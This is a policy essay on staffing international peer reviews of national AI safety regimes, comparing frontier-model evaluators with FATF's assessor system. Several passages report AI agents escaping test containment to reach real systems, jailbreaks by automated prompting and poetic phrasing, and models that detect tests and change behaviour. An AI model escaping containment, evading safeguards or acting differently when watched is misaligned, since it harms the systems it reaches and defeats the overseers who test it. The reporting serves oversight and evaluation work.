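# Who could assess national AI safety regimes: finding, training and clearing peer reviewers

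## What an assessor of a national AI safety regime has to judge

In a peer review, experts from other states assess one state's laws and practice against a shared standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, calls its version mutual evaluation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a similar exercise in which serving regulators examine how another country regulates nuclear safety. The members of the review team are called assessors. They examine the state's system and write a report in which they describe it, judge how well it works and recommend changes.

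A team of this kind would examine a national AI safety regime, meaning a state's laws, regulators, testing bodies and enforcement practice for risks from advanced AI. Most of those risks come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model might help someone break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen, or it might act outside its operators' control. The assessors would ask whether the state could catch a dangerous model, but would leave the approval of individual models to the state.

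FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* divides every evaluation into two parts, technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, FATF checks whether the laws and institutions required by its 40 Recommendations exist. For effectiveness, it uses 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether those laws and institutions achieve what they are meant to. The assessed state bears the burden of proving that its framework works, given the risks it faces. FATF emphasizes effectiveness because it wants countries to use the laws they pass.

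California showed in 2026 why an assessor has to check what a frontier AI safety law covers, not only that it exists. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way of producing evidence for later policy. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI has since asked the state to amend the law so that developers must monitor models still under training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI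 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An assessor would have found this gap by asking how the law applied to the best-known incident of the year.

If the shared standard had required laws to cover models in testing, however, the same gap would have counted as a failure of technical compliance. Whether a gap counts as such a failure depends on what the standard requires, and states have not agreed on a standard for AI safety regimes.

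### Whether anyone does this now

At the end of November 2026, no international body reviewed national AI safety regimes. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The UN's news service described this as a call to begin discussions (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Finland, Norway and Singapore have suggested more ambitious ideas, including an international institution that could enable verification, but these also remain proposals (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

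The closest agreement drafted so far is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Conference of the Parties would monitor how members implement it. But the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

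The UN, the G7 and a network of AI safety institutes also do related work, but none of it involves sending a team to examine a state. The UN has a scientific panel that writes an annual report, and a Global Dialogue where governments share their practices (UN Geneva, 2025). The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, works on evaluation methods, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* explains that, under the G7's Hiroshima process, organisations voluntarily report on their own risk mitigation.

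### The parts of a regime

A team would probably start with the law, and it takes some care to establish which rules apply on a given day. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. TRT Haber's *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi* reports that the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An assessor using the original text in 2026 would look for duties that did not yet apply.

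Reviewers of the United States would have to decide whether state law counts towards the national regime. No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. California has binding duties, and Singer and colleagues note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. FATF's peer reviewers assess roughly one financial system per country, whereas the strongest US law on AI safety may bind developers in one state and leave the rest of the country to voluntary agreements.

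An assessor also has to judge the regulator's powers and staff. The EU's AI Office can request information from model providers and impose sanctions, and it has legal guarantees of access to models that institutes elsewhere often lack, as *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out. China shows why powers and staff need separate checks. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, but Delo reports that this authority is spread over several agencies, some of them short of technical capacity. Many of the strongest experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. An assessor who read only the statutes would miss this split between legal powers and technical expertise.

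The third part is the testing body. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, eleven jurisdictions have set up an AI safety institute or something like it. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US testing centre at 15 million dollars and that of its British counterpart at almost 90 million, although US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. Third Way, a US think tank that wants mandatory vetting of frontier models, calls the American budget too small for systematic assessment. Sometimes it is unclear whether a country has a testing body at all. CEPA, another think tank, lists China among the countries that have founded an institute, whereas Delo reports that China has no specialised central body for AI safety. An assessor would have to find out whether the Chinese institute tests models and whether anyone in government has to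 listen to it.

A clean record is least informative in incident reporting. If a regulator has received no reports in a year, perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps companies kept quiet or the legal definition of an incident left out the ones that occurred. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and must choose how to triage it. A government also needs people who can respond to reports. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

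Finally, an assessor has to judge enforcement. The European Commission's power to fine under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, with a top penalty of 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Sada El-Balad's *لائحة الشفافية للاتحاد الاوروبي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل حيز التنفيذ*. That power is enough to establish technical compliance on this point, but a team visiting at the end of November would have had less than four months of enforcement practice on which to judge effectiveness.

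A government's ability to force developers to act is, on its own, a poor measure of its safety regime. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after concern about a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. The government changed a developer's behaviour, but an assessor would still want to know whether it had good grounds and whether Anthropic could have appealed.

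No peer review of national AI safety regimes exists, so no organisation has set out the skills its assessors would need. The skills in the table below are inferred from the work assessors would do. "Supervisory" skill means experience of overseeing companies by inspecting them, reading what they submit and following up. Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards.

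| Part of the regime | Technical compliance: what should exist | Effectiveness: what would show that it works | Skill needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law | Duties on developers, with a clear statement of which models and stages of development they cover | The duties reach the models that pose the risk | Legal, with advice from a model evaluator on which models those are |
| Regulator's powers and staff | Power to demand documents and access; a budget and filled posts | Staff use the powers and understand the answers they get | Supervisory, with legal help on the powers |
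| Testing body | A mandate, access to models, enough computing power | Its tests would reveal a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard | Model evaluation, with cyber or biological security for those dangers |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report, a deadline, an office that receives reports | Serious incidents reach the office in time and lead to action | Supervisory, with cyber security to trace causes |
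| Enforcement | Fines, orders, a route of appeal | Developers correct failures, and penalties rest on sound evidence | Legal and supervisory |

### Two views of "qualified"

Lawyers and regulators could do most of the work listed in that table. The disagreement is about the testing body and whether team members should be chosen based on the requirements in its row.

On one view, experience as a regulator is enough. The team is judging an institution, and someone who has supervised banks or reactors for fifteen years knows how institutions fail. They have seen companies overwhelm an agency with documents and seen inspectors' recommendations lead to no action. They can compare a testing budget with the number of models waiting for a test, and they can ask the testing body to explain its methods. If its staff cannot explain them to a fellow official, that failure is itself a finding. Requiring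 every assessor to be a proven evaluator would also mean recruiting from a profession that is only now forming. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that no institution, public or private, has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

The opposing view is that nobody can judge a state's model testing without being able to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) provides much of the argument for this view, although it is about auditing companies. It argues that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and "require expert interpretation". The most demanding of its four assurance levels calls for verification that holds up even against deception. The *Five-step roadmap* lists "qualified examiners" among the things evaluation needs. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the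 real world, sometimes because the results are inflated and sometimes because the test environment differs too much from real conditions.

I think the main difficulty is that a clean report can mean either that the model is safe or that the test was weak. In a mature field, a regulator can check whether the testers followed the accepted procedure, but AI has few accepted procedures. *AI Safety Institutes*, written around 2024, found no standard approach to the quality and consistency of evaluations. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California only passed its law on standards for independent verification organisations in September 2026. Until such standards settle, it seems right to require hands-on skill for assessing the testing body. The requirement seems excessive for the other four parts, where a gifted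 evaluator with no experience of government might well do worse than a retired bank supervisor. An assessor with hands-on skill would not have to rerun tests during the visit and could learn a lot from the logs.

### A model that an institute calls safe

Suppose a state's AI safety institute tests a new model for four weeks and reports that it is safe to release. In one test, the institute tried 100 times to make the model attack a simulated company network, and no attempt succeeded. The assessors receive the report and the underlying records, and spend a day with the staff.

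The lawyer would first check whether a statute gave the institute access to the model or the developer volunteered it, in which case the developer may also have chosen the terms. The lawyer would also check whether "safe to release" has a legal definition with a threshold or is the institute's own phrase, and whether anyone could have stopped the release if the report had found the model unsafe. If no one had that power, the report was only advice, however good the testing.

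A regulator would spend less time on the document than on how it was produced and used. They would ask who read it and whether those readers put any questions to the institute. They would also ask whether the testers wanted four weeks or the developer allowed only that long before a launch date. The regulator would look for an earlier report with a bad result and trace what the government did about it. They would want to discuss it with the institute if it had never delivered a bad result, or if the model had been updated since the test. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose work Biometric Update discusses, argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, and that someone should revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures.

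Only the model evaluator can say much about the 100 attempts, which show less than they seem to even on generous assumptions. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* close to 3/*n*, so 100 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of almost 3%. At that rate, a million similar requests from the public could produce almost 30,000 successes. The evaluator would then question the assumptions. The testers may have used one crude prompt 100 times, where a determined attacker would have tried fifty clever ones. They may have had only an ordinary customer's access, with no view of the model's internal workings. The simulated network may have been so artificial that the model could recognise it as a test. None of these flaws would change the lawyer's or the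 regulator's findings.

The evaluator has limits as well. If the institute had also tested whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, a biosecurity specialist would have to judge whether the model's answers were useful to an attacker or only sounded useful. CEPA points out that national institutes have access to national security information that developers lack. An institute that based its questions on such information might refuse to show them to a foreign assessor.

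## Where people who can evaluate frontier AI work

A review team that wanted a hands-on model evaluator would have to borrow one from an existing employer, and few organisations employ them. Britain's AI safety institute has around a hundred technical staff, and its American counterpart has roughly an eighth of the British institute's funding. A handful of small outside organisations test models for the developers. The developers also have their own evaluation teams, whose size is the largest unknown in any count of evaluators.

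### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, puts the whole workforce at roughly 100. The counts may differ because the institute has grown or because it defines "technical" broadly. Either way, about 100 is a sensible upper figure for people there who can do evaluation work, and those who could lead it abroad without supervision must be fewer.

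The Star describes some of that work. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team that attacks safeguards also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Other staff measure what models can do, for instance by setting them a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Some study whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An assessor who had done this work would know what to ask of another country's testers.

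HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million, almost twice its current annual budget.

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

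Sources disagree about the centre's budget. A letter to the House of Representatives' leading appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), says that Congress allocated it 10 million dollars. NIST's *budget updates and discussion* (2026) gives a baseline of 11 million and requests 28 million for the 2027 financial year. IFP, a think tank, gives 15 million, as Delo does, and estimates that the centre needs at least 84 million a year for the tasks the government has set it, three times what NIST requested.

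The centre's headcount is missing from all of these, but its budget allows a rough estimate. Britain spends about £660,000 a year per technical employee, including grants, other staff and all other spending. That is about $880,000 at The Star's exchange rate, and at the same ratio the centre's $10 million would support 11 technical staff. If it spent the whole budget on staff who cost $250,000 each, it could have 40. The true number could fall outside this range if other agencies lend it staff, but it would be hard to reach anything near 100.

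The centre has also had trouble keeping staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes departures and a director whom the government hired and fired within days in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre is so small that these three could be a noticeable share of its staff who are fit to serve on a review.

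There is less public data on most other institutes. The table gives what is known, and "missing" means no dependable current figure is available.

| Institute | Staff | Budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 100+ technical (self-reported); about 100 in all (The Star) | £66m a year (self-reported) | Tests models before and after release; researches safeguards |
| US CAISSI | Missing | $10m to $15m a year, depending on the source | Tests under voluntary agreements; assesses foreign models |
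| EU AI Office | 125+ in all roles (self-reported, 2025) | Missing | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Canada | Missing | C$50m over five years (government's 2024 launch figure) | Researches risks from advanced AI |
| Japan | Missing | Missing | Writes guidance on evaluation, from within a government IT agency |
| Singapore | Missing | Missing | Researches testing methods, from a university centre |
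| South Korea | Missing | Missing | Researches and tests, from within a state electronics institute |
| India | Missing | Missing | Coordinates work at universities and other partners |
| China | Missing | Missing | Links existing research institutions in an association |

The EU AI Office has the highest number in the staff column, but that includes lawyers, economists and policy officials. The office would be a good place to find an assessor for the law or for enforcement, but the total doesn't show how many of its staff could analyse a failed cyber test. The Canadian figure works out at C$10 million a year, which has to pay for research as well as staff. Institutes of this size might be able to spare one evaluator for a few weeks, but their own work would suffer.

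A count by country also doesn't show how many of the evaluators working in Britain are foreign nationals. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, is American. A peer review with members from "other states" would therefore need a rule for whether an assessor's state is set by nationality or by employer. If it were set by employer, a review of the United Kingdom would lose the institute's staff, the largest known group of public evaluators in the world. If it were set by nationality, the institute's American staff might be barred from reviewing the United States.

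### Outside evaluators, and one contractor in particular

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models but are part of neither the developer nor government. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation that tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Reliable staff and budget figures are missing for both. A third evaluator, Irregular, became widely known in the summer of 2026 because its tests went wrong.

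Irregular is a company in Tel Aviv that runs the environments in which developers test their models' hacking skills. A former AI researcher at IBM and a former Google employee founded it in 2023. It has raised $80 million, and the data firm PitchBook puts its staff at about 35, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a report by CNBC.

In late July, Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google that their models had breached real systems during its tests, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Each company informed the public separately, and Google did so last.

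The companies' explanations differ in emphasis. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines running its Claude model open to the internet while the model was told it had no access (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). OpenAI wrote on 4 August that a faulty configuration on Irregular's platform had let its models reach the public internet. Meta said it had learned of its incident from Irregular and promised a full account once it had established the facts. According to Antena 3, Irregular said that all the incidents came from one problem in the evaluation environment, that Anthropic had flagged it first, and that no model had broken out of an isolated system. When Martin asked in early August whether other clients had the same problem, Irregular would not go into details. Google had not disclosed anything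 at that point.

Irregular, a firm with about 35 employees including founders and office staff, was running cyber tests for four of the largest AI developers at once, and one fault affected all four. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, told CNBC that Irregular is one of the few organisations with the skills for security testing at the highest level, and named METR and Apollo as others. This is one industry insider's opinion. The case also concerns only cyber testing, and developers may have more choice when they need a biologist. But it would be odd for four rivals to use the same cyber tester if there had been a dozen equally good ones.

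Peer reviewers might visit two countries, examine the oversight of two developers, and receive evidence from the same contractor in both. They might take the two results as independent confirmation, even though a single mistake by the contractor could have made both wrong. They would need to ask who built each test environment, and the people best able to judge the answer may have worked for that contractor or one of its clients.

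### Inside the developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on safety controls, according to The Star. Total headcounts for these companies would be a poor guide to the number of evaluators, because a "safety" team can include people who train models to refuse requests, write policy or monitor customers for abuse. Only some team members design and run tests for dangerous capabilities. No available count separates these jobs.

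Indirect evidence suggests that the developers are the main source of experienced people. The AI Security Institute says that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. It also says that Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, whom it lists as chief scientist and research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute's careers page now calls Irving its former chief scientist, so even the best-funded institute may not keep its senior staff for long.

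Some people with relevant skill work in none of these places. Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by phrasing their requests as poetry, according to The Star. The British institute publishes many of its testing tools, and a bright doctoral student can learn a good deal from them. Safeguards on a public chatbot are the easiest thing to practise on, since anyone with an account can try to break them. Testing an unreleased model for its ability to attack a network requires an invitation from the developer and a lot of computing power. Many more people could therefore probe a chatbot than have run the kind of pre-release evaluation that a national institute performs, and a review needs at least some people who have run one.

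### Pay, computing power and access

Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there, The Star reports, and some call the job a "tour of duty". The institute's top salary for these staff is about a tenth of a $2 million offer. People who accept such a pay cut care about public service, which is a good trait in an assessor. But a tour of duty is temporary, so an international body that trained such people could expect many to return to industry within a few years.

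Paying a hundred people the maximum salary of £145,000 would cost the British institute £14.5 million, under a quarter of its £66 million budget. Evaluators also need a lot of expensive equipment. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, whereas the American centre's yearly budget might not pay for many large experiments. An evaluator who moves to a country without such resources can still read other people's results, but will find it hard to stay in practice.

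Governments can raise salaries and buy computers, but they have less control over access to unreleased models, because most of the companies that make them are American. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from the public, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Its findings came out six days after the announcement. But in September the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

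By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that this would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The agreements are voluntary, and The Star reports that even the British researchers don't learn how companies train their best models.

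These causes reinforce one another. Developers share models with institutes that have enough skilled staff to find something useful, and skilled staff want to work at institutes that have the models. A government starting from nothing has to recruit good people for a job in which they may never work with a frontier model before its release. If a peer review asked every member state to nominate an evaluator, some nominees would have tested several unreleased systems, while others would know such tests only from published reports.

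### Whether officials of different states can test together

The institutes have had an international network since November 2024, when its ten founding members met in San Francisco. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods, try to agree on good practice and run joint tests.

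Singapore's institute led one of those tests in early 2025 to check whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, on over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Both human annotators and a language model graded the answers.

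The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the automated grader when the participants compared it with the human reviewers. The participants concluded that future tests need translations suited to the local culture, clearer guidelines for human graders, and more careful testing of the automated grader's instructions. An institute that had tested a model only in English, and used another model to grade the results, could have missed weaknesses that its own citizens would run into. Officials from nine jurisdictions were well placed to notice this, since no single institute could easily have assembled the same range of languages.

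The exercise is good evidence that institutes with very different budgets can agree on a shared test, carry it out and publish what they learned, including the flaws in their own method. A peer review would be more demanding. The exercise used open-weight models, so nobody had to negotiate access to a company's secrets or decide which governments could see the results. The participants were also examining two companies' products, whereas assessors would be telling a fellow government that its institute does poor work, which might be much harder even for colleagues who work well together on a set of prompts.

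A later exercise tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber security. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores because testing agents was still so new. The United States, which had helped to lead the network's first pilot in November 2024, took part in neither of these exercises. Its centre's remit now includes a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An American official could still test models alongside a Korean one, but the centre seems less likely to volunteer its few evaluators for reviews that might recommend stricter rules.

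In Britain, by contrast, Prime Minister Andy Burnham says in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that he is opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, the nearest thing so far to an offer of staff for work abroad. He also offers the institute's help to AI companies that want independent evaluation, and has asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The same hundred or so people would have to do all of this work.

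### Audit laws will need the same people

Demand for evaluators is about to grow for reasons unrelated to peer review. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California's new law on independent verification organisations will create similar work. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed to work with "independent auditors", who are to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, but companies that follow it will still need to hire auditors.

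Even a few audits could make evaluators hard to find. If five developers each need an annual audit, and each audit takes four experienced evaluators three months, the work comes to 60 person-months a year, or five full-time jobs. But if the audits all fall due at the same time, they require 20 people at once, which is more than half of Irregular's staff. Anyone organizing a peer review in the same quarter would be competing for evaluators with companies that have a legal deadline and much more money.

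Auditing firms are likely to outcompete peer review for these people at first. An auditor can charge a developer a commercial fee, while a government that lends an employee to an international team usually gains only experience. Audits also happen every year, so a firm can offer a permanent job, whereas a review of a given country might happen once in several years and last a few weeks.

Over time, the audit laws could increase the supply of evaluators. Steady, well-paid demand gives universities a reason to teach evaluation and firms a reason to hire beginners. Much of an audit is checking records and procedures, which an ordinary auditor can learn to do under an evaluator's guidance. By the early 2030s, several hundred people may have examined a frontier developer from the outside, many of them in countries that have no such people today. But the first audits under the Illinois law are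 due in 2028, and it takes years to train someone who can lead one. An AI peer review that began before then would have to recruit from roughly today's pool.

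## FATF: assessors that member governments must supply

FATF borrows most of its assessors from its members' governments. Prosecutors, bank supervisors and police officers join a team for one evaluation and then return to their usual work. FATF has too few permanent staff to evaluate its members on its own, so it obliges every member to lend people and plans to charge those that lend too few. An AI review could copy this arrangement, which would suit a body that can't match developers' salaries.

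The rules are in the Procedures for FATF's fifth round of evaluations, which began in 2024. In each round, FATF evaluates every member once. FATF (2024) updated the Procedures in October of that year, and FATF (2022), the web page for the Procedures, lists a further amendment in June 2026. FATF (2026) does not mention this amendment in its public summary of that month's plenary, the meeting at which members take FATF's decisions. Anyone copying a rule from the October 2024 text, including the charge and its 2031 deadline, should first check it against the amended version.

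### The duty to contribute and the charge

The October 2024 text requires every member to supply assessors, reviewers, follow-up experts and lead reviewers. The reviewers come from outside the assessment team and check its draft report. Follow-up experts later judge whether the country has fixed its problems. Lead reviewers do similar work on the countries with the most serious failings, which FATF monitors through its International Co-operation Review Group.

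The Plenary has set a formula for each member's minimum contribution, but the Procedures do not state it. In an early draft from April 2022, FATF (2022) expected the largest countries to provide assessors at least nine times during the round. The draft left the general minimum blank in one paragraph and put it at five in the next, describing this as "a huge effort for smaller countries". The secretariat, FATF's permanent staff, was to help those countries by giving them priority when it formed teams and by considering which expertise they wanted to offer and which countries they wanted to assess. The Plenary had not yet settled any of this, so the final numbers may differ.

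Five is close to what simple arithmetic suggests. If FATF evaluates every member once with a team of five or six, the average member has to fill five or six places per round, however many members there are. Each evaluation also normally needs two reviewers from FATF members, which raises the average to seven or eight before any follow-up work. Experts from outside FATF's membership lower it a little. If a member supplies fewer people than the average, other members have to make up the shortfall.

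The secretariat estimates how many people FATF will need, and each member's share, at the start of the round and every two years after that. The resulting targets are not binding, but the secretariat monitors progress and updates the Plenary at least once a year, so members have plenty of warning before the deadline.

A member that is still short of assessors when the round ends in June 2031 will have to pay a charge that reflects the value of those it did not provide. The Plenary can also suspend or remove a member for serious or continuous failure to meet its basic commitments. FATF suspended Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood in June 2026, but it seems unlikely to suspend a country over a small shortfall in assessors.

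The charge addresses a free-rider problem. A government that lends a prosecutor pays her salary and loses some of her work, while all members benefit from the report. Without a charge, each government saves the most by sending nobody and leaving the work to the others. But FATF bases the charge on the value of the missing people, so it works more like a price than a fine, and a rich member whose experts are overworked may prefer to pay. The money would also arrive after the round had ended, too late to staff any evaluation that lacked people. Until 2031, FATF has to rely on members not wanting to look bad in front of one another.

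### Whether the fourth round ran short of people

FATF presumably planned a charge because some members had contributed too little to the fourth round, but the evidence is indirect. There seems to be no public count of how many assessors each member supplied, or of how often FATF delayed an evaluation because it couldn't find a team.

A change in FATF's criteria for choosing assessors suggests that employers had not always released them for the whole job. The April 2022 draft had six criteria, and the October 2024 text has nine. One addition is the candidate's commitment, "supported by their Head of Delegation", to make the necessary time available. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, a short guide to the new rules, describes an evaluation as "complex and time-consuming" and explains that FATF used experience from the fourth round to revise the Procedures.

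The fourth round also took a long time. About 20 evaluations under its 2013 methodology were still unfinished in June 2024, including those by the regional bodies that apply FATF's standards to their own members, according to the 2023–24 annual report by FATF (2025). In February 2021, when FATF introduced plans to help the regional bodies finish, one assessment body had completed only 14% of its reports. A shortage of assessors may have caused some of the delay, but the pandemic also stopped visits, and some assessed countries may have been slow to respond.

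An article in AML Intelligence (2022), a trade publication on financial crime, predicted that the shorter fifth round would strain the countries that must provide assessors and reviewers. This forecast doesn't show that the fourth round was short of assessors or reviewers. The article also said that in poorer countries, the officials responsible for reform often also have to report on it to FATF. A ministry in that position would find it especially hard to lend one of them to a foreign evaluation.

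Members therefore probably contributed unevenly, and FATF's choice of remedy suggests that they thought so too. None of this evidence shows how many members fell short, or by how much.

### Who joins a team

A team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. FATF may add people if the country being assessed faces unusual risks. FATF's president confirms the members, normally at least seven months before the team visits the country.

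When selecting assessors, FATF considers candidates' practical experience, any evaluations they have done before, and their performance on the assessor course, which everyone must pass. Candidates must be willing to act impartially and follow the rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They must have time for the work, get on with colleagues from other cultures and speak with "diplomatic sensitivity". Where possible, at least one member of the team should have assessed a country before.

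Other criteria depend on the country and the rest of the team. The country chooses whether its evaluation is in English or French. FATF must then find people who work in that language and understand the country's type of legal system, while balancing regions and genders. It also considers the country's economy and its trading and cultural links. Even an excellent common law expert who speaks only English may be of little use for a civil law country that has chosen French. The usable supply of assessors can therefore be smaller than the number trained.

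With the assessed country's consent, the secretariat can invite a guest expert from a regional body, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank. It normally invites no more than one, or two in exceptional cases, and the invitations depend on reciprocity. FATF may also consider experts from other bodies that conduct assessments, such as the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which examines how states counter terrorism.

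Three reviewers then check the team's work from outside. Two usually come from FATF and one from another assessment body, and none may come from the same country as an assessor. They comment first on the team's planned focus and later on the second draft of its report, looking for weak reasoning and departures from FATF's standards or earlier decisions. They can divide the report among themselves as long as they cover all of it. Reviewing takes far less time than assessing, and most of it is reading.

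The secretariat had 68 staff, including 51 who worked on policy, according to FATF's 2023–24 report. Members had seconded or lent eight of the 68. In an evaluation, the secretariat helps assessors interpret the standards, keeps the process moving and checks that evidence supports their analysis. It must also support the assessed country, so it would be awkward for its staff to write the findings.

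The secretariat's staff would also be too few to carry out the evaluations. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each of its three annual plenaries, or six to nine a year. At five or six assessors per evaluation, that requires 30 to 54 people a year. The secretariat would have to assign to evaluations most of its policy staff, who also support work on new standards, training and the regional bodies.

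### What an assessor does, from preparation to plenary

An assessor's work lasts well over a year. If a country's report is due at the June 2028 Plenary, the country must submit information on its laws and institutions by 1 March 2027 under FATF's calendar. The assessors' visit must come at least seven months later, so it could take place in October 2027. The team then has about eight months to write a report that the Plenary can adopt.

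The assessors spend the months before the visit mostly reading and asking questions. Within two weeks of the March deadline, they begin discussing the country's risks with its officials, who present their own view. The assessors compare this view with outside sources and draft a scoping note that lists the areas they will examine more or less closely. They send it to the country and the reviewers by the beginning of April, and the reviewers have two weeks to respond. The assessors also ask selected foreign governments how well the country cooperates with them. If smuggling across a shared border is a problem, for instance, they might ask the neighbour's customs agency. The final scoping note is due at least six weeks before the visit, which in this example means August.

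The assessors check the laws during the same period. Of the 40 Recommendations, they need to review only those where the country has made significant changes since its last report, and those where FATF has changed the standard and nobody has yet assessed the country against the new version. This leaves more time for the harder question of whether the laws work.

After the visit, the team drafts the report, meets the country's officials to discuss disagreements, and defends its findings before a working group and the Plenary. After adoption, the team makes final corrections and, if the country has serious failings, may have to brief the people who will monitor it. The Plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and FATF planned to publish them in September or October, after a further check for quality and consistency. On a similar schedule, the report in the example would be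 published about a year and a half after the assessors received the first documents.

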